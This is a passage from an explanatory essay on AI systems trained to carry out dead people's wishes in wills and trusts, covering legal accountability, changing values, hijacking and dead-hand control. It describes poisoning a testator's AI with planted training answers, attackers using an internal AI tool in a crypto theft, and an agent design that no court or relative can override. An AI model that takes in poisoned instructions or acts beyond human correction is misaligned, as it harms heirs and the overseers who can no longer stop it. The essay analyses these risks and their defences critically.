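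Murphy explains that software apparently cannot be a trustee under current law. Most American states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve. Nobody can sue a program, hold it liable or regulate it as they could a trustee. He and Hirsch suggest getting round this by making a limited liability company the trustee. A human would manage the company, and its operating agreement could require the manager to follow the program's directions.

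Murphy describes the manager as a safeguard against the program's errors. But a manager who has to follow every direction can't stop a bad one. If the manager may refuse, the human has the final say in the cases where it matters, and the program is closer to an adviser. English law would also pose a difficulty, because a manager who signs whatever a digital copy of the settlor proposes looks much like the trustees in *Turner v Turner* (1984). For years they had signed whatever documents the settlor put in front of them, without thinking about the decisions for themselves, and the court held that the resulting gifts of trust property were invalid.

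The company is only one option. In their most cautious option, the program advises a human trustee as a "living letter of wishes". In an ordinary letter of wishes, the settlor gives the trustees guidance that they should consider but need not follow. With more authority, the program could share decisions with human co-trustees, or act as a trust director or protector, who holds certain powers over the trust without being its trustee. In the least cautious option, the program would make the main decisions with minimal human oversight.

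Taxes may discourage settlors from going that far. American settlors often give up control of their property to keep it out of their taxable estate or beyond creditors' reach. Murphy warns that a settlor who keeps too much control through the program could lose these benefits. A closer imitation of the settlor makes it easier to argue that the settlor never gave up control. According to McGuireWoods, the two lawyers conclude that a properly structured trust could apparently name such a program as a decision-maker, but that whether anyone should do so is a separate question.

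### The case against AI trustees

In English trust law, the fullest argument against the idea is Lloyd Brown's 2025 article, *AI and trusteeship*. Brown responds to scholars who think AI could become a fiduciary, someone who must act loyally in another person's interests, as a trustee must. By his account, Anselmo Reyes believes AI could be an acceptable trustee for trusts that a settlor deliberately sets up, and that it would be cheaper and more consistent than a human, with human "protectors" to help it and contract law to deal with programming errors. Zhaoyi Li makes a more cautious case for artificial fiduciaries on company boards, always with a human involved. Aleksei Gudkov compares AI to a "quasi-person" that people could choose to entrust with fiduciary duties.

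Brown's main reply is that somebody has to be accountable. AI has no legal personality, so a beneficiary who loses money has no claim against it. The Trustee Act 2000 allows trustees to delegate some functions, but only to agents and others who can bear responsibility. He concludes that trustees may use AI for operational work, such as keeping accounts or calculating shares, but must make discretionary decisions themselves.

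Brown also argues that trusteeship requires a kind of judgment that AI lacks. One example is *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), in which an heir entitled to 46/80 of a company's shares asked the trustees to transfer them. This would have given him a controlling stake, which is worth more per share than a minority one. To be fair to the other heirs, the court had all the shares sold on the open market instead. Brown considers such reasoning beyond AI's current capabilities, but he offers no test of this, and the extra value of a controlling stake is a standard point in finance. His argument about accountability is stronger because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

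Parliament could change the rules on accountability without making AI a legal person. Brown himself mentions the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which shifts responsibility for accidents in self-driving mode from the driver to insurers, developers and manufacturers. A similar statute could make the supplier of a trustee program liable for its mistakes, although this would not satisfy his further objection that a trustee needs a conscience.

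Brown has general-purpose tools in mind when he says AI cannot tell a trustee whether a particular payment would reflect the settlor's intentions. A system that the settlor had trained and tested would be built for that purpose. It is not clear whether Brown would class its work as operational or discretionary, since predicting what the settlor would have wanted is more than bookkeeping but still leaves the decision to the trustee. The advisory version of Murphy and Hirsch's proposal could probably fit within his limits if the trustee actually weighed the prediction against everything else.

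Beneficiaries might struggle to check that this had happened. As Brown notes, *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964) confirmed that trustees do not have to disclose the reasons for their decisions. A grandchild whom the trustee turned down might never learn that a prediction had played a part, or how often the system had been wrong about similar cases.

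## What goes wrong when values change, systems are hijacked or the dead keep control

A trained system could pass its tests, have a proper legal role and still do harm later. Schafer names three dangers at the end of his paper: the owner's values may change, somebody may take over the system, and the dead may gain too much control over the living.

### Values that change

Schafer's design assumes that a person's moral preferences stay the same and only the circumstances change. He calls this "highly unrealistic" and notes that people outgrow their youthful ideals. A testator who trains the system at 50 and dies at 80 may have changed his mind about religion, divorce or his own children. An old will has the same weakness, but it contains only what he wrote, while the system would apply his former opinions to questions he never considered.

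Repeating the test would reveal the problem while the owner is still alive. The owner in the earlier example gave the same answer to 180 of 200 questions after a few weeks. If the number fell to 150 after five years, ordinary inconsistency could hardly explain the drop, and the owner would need to retrain the system.

Research on changes of this kind mostly concerns medical treatment. In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. These often changed along with patients' health, mood or understanding of their illness. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home.

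Counting anyone who changed "at least once" makes people look less stable than they are. Studies that interviewed patients more often found more change, partly because each extra interview adds another chance of error. Suppose a patient's view never changes, but the patient answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. This patient has an 18% chance of appearing to change after two interviews and a 52% chance after seven, the most interviews in any of the studies. The review therefore doesn't show that half of seriously ill patients change their values, but it does suggest that a single recorded answer is a poor guide. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research in which only 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences were stable.

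Some values are more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study that followed frail older people for 24 weeks, 86% were consistent about the importance of being comfortable, but only 61% about the importance of extending life. Unfortunately, extending life is often what a living will has to address. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) also found little evidence about people over 80.

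None of these studies covered inheritance. Opinions about who belongs to the family may be more stable than opinions about resuscitation, although a quarrel or reconciliation could change them suddenly.

An owner could reduce the risk by retraining the system every few years and after events such as a divorce or a serious diagnosis. The system should also report the date of the answers behind each prediction. Retraining is also risky, because a relative could persuade a confused owner to change the answers. A will is invalid if the testator lacked the mental capacity to make it, and a similar test would make sense for retraining.

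Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, rather than relying on recorded preferences. If the patient is unconscious, only the family can decide. A trained system could still inform them, but the more the patient's condition had changed since training, the less weight its predictions would deserve.

### A system that goes on learning

Once the owner dies, they can no longer retrain the system. *On Living and Undead Wills*, a 2020 chapter in a book that Schafer edited with Lilian Edwards and Edina Harbinja, revisits ZombAIs and proposes a version that keeps learning after its owner's death. The earlier aim was to preserve the testator's intentions as they stood. The chapter also uses the Roman idea of *lares et penates*, the guiding spirits of a household, as a model for "family AIs".

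Whose values such a system would apply depends on what it learns from. A testator in 1985, for example, might have wanted to exclude grandchildren born outside marriage. If the system learns only new facts, such as the existence of another grandchild, it still applies his values. If it learns how people of his age and background later changed their minds, it predicts the view he might have reached had he lived. He might have preferred that, but he might also have never changed his mind, as some of them didn't. If it learns from conversations with his heirs, its answers will drift towards their values, even though they have money at stake.

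While alive, the owner could partly test whether continued learning helps the system follow changes in their views. The programmer would train two copies of the system on the owner's answers from ten years ago, let one keep learning from other sources, and see which better predicts the owner's answers today. If the learning copy did no better, there would be little reason to let the system keep learning after the owner's death. Even a good result over ten years would be weak evidence of how well the system would do over fifty.

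A family AI would avoid the pretence of speaking for one dead person. It would be more like a family constitution that each generation could amend. But a court could no longer treat its answers as evidence of what the testator intended, and the original system was meant to provide that evidence.

### The hijacked system

In the strict sense, a ZombAI is a trained system that a third party has taken over. People believe they are hearing from its owner, but the system is, in Schafer's words, "under control of a malicious agency". The name fits because security specialists already called a hijacked computer a zombie.

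Someone whose email account has been hacked can tell everyone that the messages are false, but a dead testator cannot disown the answers of a hijacked system. Other people may have trouble recognising a false answer because they consult the system about matters the testator never discussed, so a surprising answer is not suspicious in itself. If the answer is that the hidden grandchild should get nothing, the other grandchildren gain and have little reason to investigate.

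Schafer imagines a hijacking in his play *Digital Pharaohs*, set in a society where people routinely train "legacy AIs" to advise their descendants. An owner might answer 20 training questions a day, but the attackers impersonate owners and submit a huge number of answers, all favouring a fake penguin charity. The AIs cannot make payments, but most people follow their advice, and the lawyers and bankers who run trusts almost always do. Fraud detection software flags the strange behaviour, and the company restores the previous week's profiles.

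That attack is easy to spot because so many AIs start favouring penguins at once. But a greedy relative would need to change only one testator's system, perhaps by giving it a dozen plausible answers about stepchildren.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports the cryptocurrency exchange's account of a theft in October 2026. The attackers spent months getting into employees' computers, then used an internal AI tool to help them take control of the exchange's wallets. The tool did not impersonate anyone, so the parallel with a ZombAI is limited. But the attackers reached a trusted system through people with legitimate access, and a system trained to represent a dead person would have such people too, at the law firm, at the software company and in the family. Binance could also apologise and promise to cover its customers' losses, which a dead person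 could not do.

The simplest protection is to stop the system from learning once its owner dies and keep copies in several places. The owner's lawyer could also hold a digital fingerprint of the system, a short code calculated from its files that no longer matches if anyone alters them. This would expose later tampering but not false answers planted earlier. The executor would need the dated record of training answers to find those, and the owner would need to have checked it from time to time.

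These protections work poorly for a system that keeps learning. Its files would change constantly, and a fingerprint cannot show whether a change came from legitimate learning or from something an attacker planted. Continued learning therefore makes the system less outdated but also easier to hijack.

### When the testator's intent should not prevail

Even if the system is secure and perfectly accurate, it is still unclear how far people should obey it. Schafer admits that his paper assumes throughout that finding the testator's true intent is desirable, and says that German law, at least, seems to support this. He cites a work on the German rule that a wrong description does no harm. Under this rule, if a testator always called his wine cellar his "library", whoever is left the "library" gets the wine.

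That rule concerns what a will means. German law separately limits a will's power by usually letting a disinherited child or spouse claim half the value of what they would have received without a will.

Schafer doubts that society should want the dead to have so much control, especially as they outnumber the living. He wants the interpreter to look for a "sustainable compromise" between what the living need and the respect they owe the dead, and expects the conflict to grow over time. An accurate system could make the compromise harder to reach. Judges have some room to adapt a vague old document to their own time, but they would lose part of that room if a machine could supply the dead person's opinion on every new question.

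*Digital Pharaohs* presents this conflict as an argument between a married couple in the Dolomites. Voters are about to decide in a referendum whether every legacy AI must be deleted within 20 years of its owner's death. If the proposal passes, people could keep recordings of the dead but could no longer ask a dead person's AI anything new. Personal trusts would also end, and their assets would go to the living.

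The husband, Dwyfan, is a refugee from flooded Scotland. His language has only 27 living native speakers, and he speaks it with the AIs of his mother and grandmother. He insists that they only give advice. His wife, Dolasilla, objects that his dead uncle's program has arranged a cleaning contract that nobody can change. The uncle's trust may cut the couple's allowance if they overrule the program, so they let a robot vacuum cleaner drive them out of their kitchen.

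Dolasilla's father left a cheap AI that she considers a grotesque caricature of him. The family lawyer had known him since school, yet trusts the AI over his own memory, partly because following it makes a lawsuit less likely. Dolasilla wants a law because her sister and her father's friends would never agree to switch the AI off. Dwyfan starts to imagine a family AI that each generation could change, and the play ends before the vote.

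The play is fiction, but the lawyer's behaviour is plausible and matters for Schafer's original proposal. A system with no legal power can still end up making the decisions if the people it advises are afraid to disagree with it. A judge who has to give reasons in public is probably less likely to defer to the system out of fear than a trustee who decides in private.

### Limits on trusts and the case for freedom

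Ordinary wills raise this problem only briefly. The executor distributes the property, usually within a few years, and the heirs can then do what they like with it. Trusts can last much longer, so the law has traditionally set them a deadline. Under the rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed in the seventeenth century, a gift was valid only if it was certain to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was made. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, puts the practical limit at about a hundred years. England and Wales now allow 125 years for most new private trusts. In the United States, Delaware abolished the rule in 1995 for everything except land, and other states followed to attract rich customers, so families there can now set up "dynasty trusts" that never have to end.

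Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, argues that states should urgently reconsider these reforms. Lawmakers who weakened the rule did not anticipate software that could keep acting on a person's intentions after death. Catanzaro warns that such software could let the dead keep property off the market, concentrate wealth and dominate their heirs indefinitely.

The warning is plausible for programs that run trusts. Human trustees die, and their successors interpret old instructions by the standards of their own time, but a program could apply the founder's values to new situations for centuries. The case for a deadline does not depend on AI. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, had already declared perpetual trusts ill advised in 2010, as Waggoner reported in *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (2010).

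A trained system might also make some trusts less rigid. A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, describes what Pennell and Weisbord call the "dead hand paradox", in which the more closely settlors try to control a trust, the less likely they are to get what they wanted. For example, a settlor might forbid the trustee to sell shares in a company that later collapses. A system that had learned the settlor's aims could support a request to a court to change the rule.

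A trust need not benefit a person. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, notes that the law already allows trusts for animals and frozen human remains, and most likely for maintaining AI companions forever. Traditionally, a trust needed beneficiaries who could take a negligent trustee to court. If a settlor could fund the upkeep of their own trained system this way, the living might inherit less, with nobody clearly entitled to object.

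Lam rejects the idea that the dead have rights over property. He asks readers to imagine a country where people could leave a vote in their will that counted in every future election. Most people would reject this, because the dead do not live with the results and cannot learn how the world has changed. Lam thinks the same reasons apply to wealth. One of his examples is Paul Smith's College in New York, where a donor offered $20 million on condition that the college add her name to its own. The courts refused to allow the change because of the terms of a bequest made decades earlier. A system that kept learning might take account of changes in the world, but its dead owner would still not live with the results.

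Defenders of testamentary freedom can reply that people work and save partly to provide for others after they die, and that the right to give property away would be worth much less if it ended just when most people want to use it. Some philosophers also believe that the dead can be wronged, for example when someone breaks a deathbed promise. The living often disagree, too. If a father leaves money in trust for his disabled daughter and her brothers would rather divide it, following his wishes protects her.

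Lam could accept this last example, since the daughter's own interests justify the trust. The example suggests that a prediction should count for more when it protects someone who depends on the trust than when it only preserves the founder's name or tastes. In *Testamentary Responsibility*, Braun (2024) takes a similar middle position, arguing that testators can be free and still have a responsibility to reflect the relationships they leave behind.

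### An agent that nobody can override

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, August 2026) describes an AI agent that starts work when its owner dies, carries out the owner's instructions and pays its own running costs. It would give the dead far more power than Schafer's system would. Hu and Long built it as a speculative design, to study how people react to a possible future. They do not cite Schafer.

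The owner has a long interview with an AI, which turns the answers into an "agentic will". The owner can revise this will until they die, and can test it by watching a simulated agent deal with a grieving relative or an impostor. When witnesses or official records confirm the death, the will becomes permanent and the agent receives the money. The agent runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single party can rewrite. It can hire other agents, continue unfinished projects and switch to better AI models, but it must always follow the will.

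Schafer's adviser gives an opinion that a judge can reject, whereas Hu and Long's agent has its own money and acts without anyone's approval. It also needs proof of its owner's death, which the owner cannot confirm. Hu and Long acknowledge that money payable on death is in effect a bounty on the owner's life, and that the system would eventually declare some missing people dead while they were still alive.

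The agents have so far existed only in simulation. Participants have drafted and rehearsed wills, but Hu and Long have not activated any of the wills or built an agent for a real dead person. Their early findings are a few individual responses, which are weak evidence of what most people would want. One participant asked for an agent that would keep retouching their social media photos for ever. Some Christian participants would let the agent speak about them but never as them.

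To guard against hijacking, the design runs the agent inside protected hardware that even the operator cannot alter. This also prevents a court or a relative with a good reason from intervening. Hu and Long give the example of Franz Kafka, who told his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. Brod refused, which is why *The Trial* survives, and they observe that a faithful agent would have burned the manuscripts. Owners can include a way to end the agent in their will, such as a court's confirmation or a vote by their descendants. But the living can use only that method, and an owner who does not trust them could choose one that is very hard to use.
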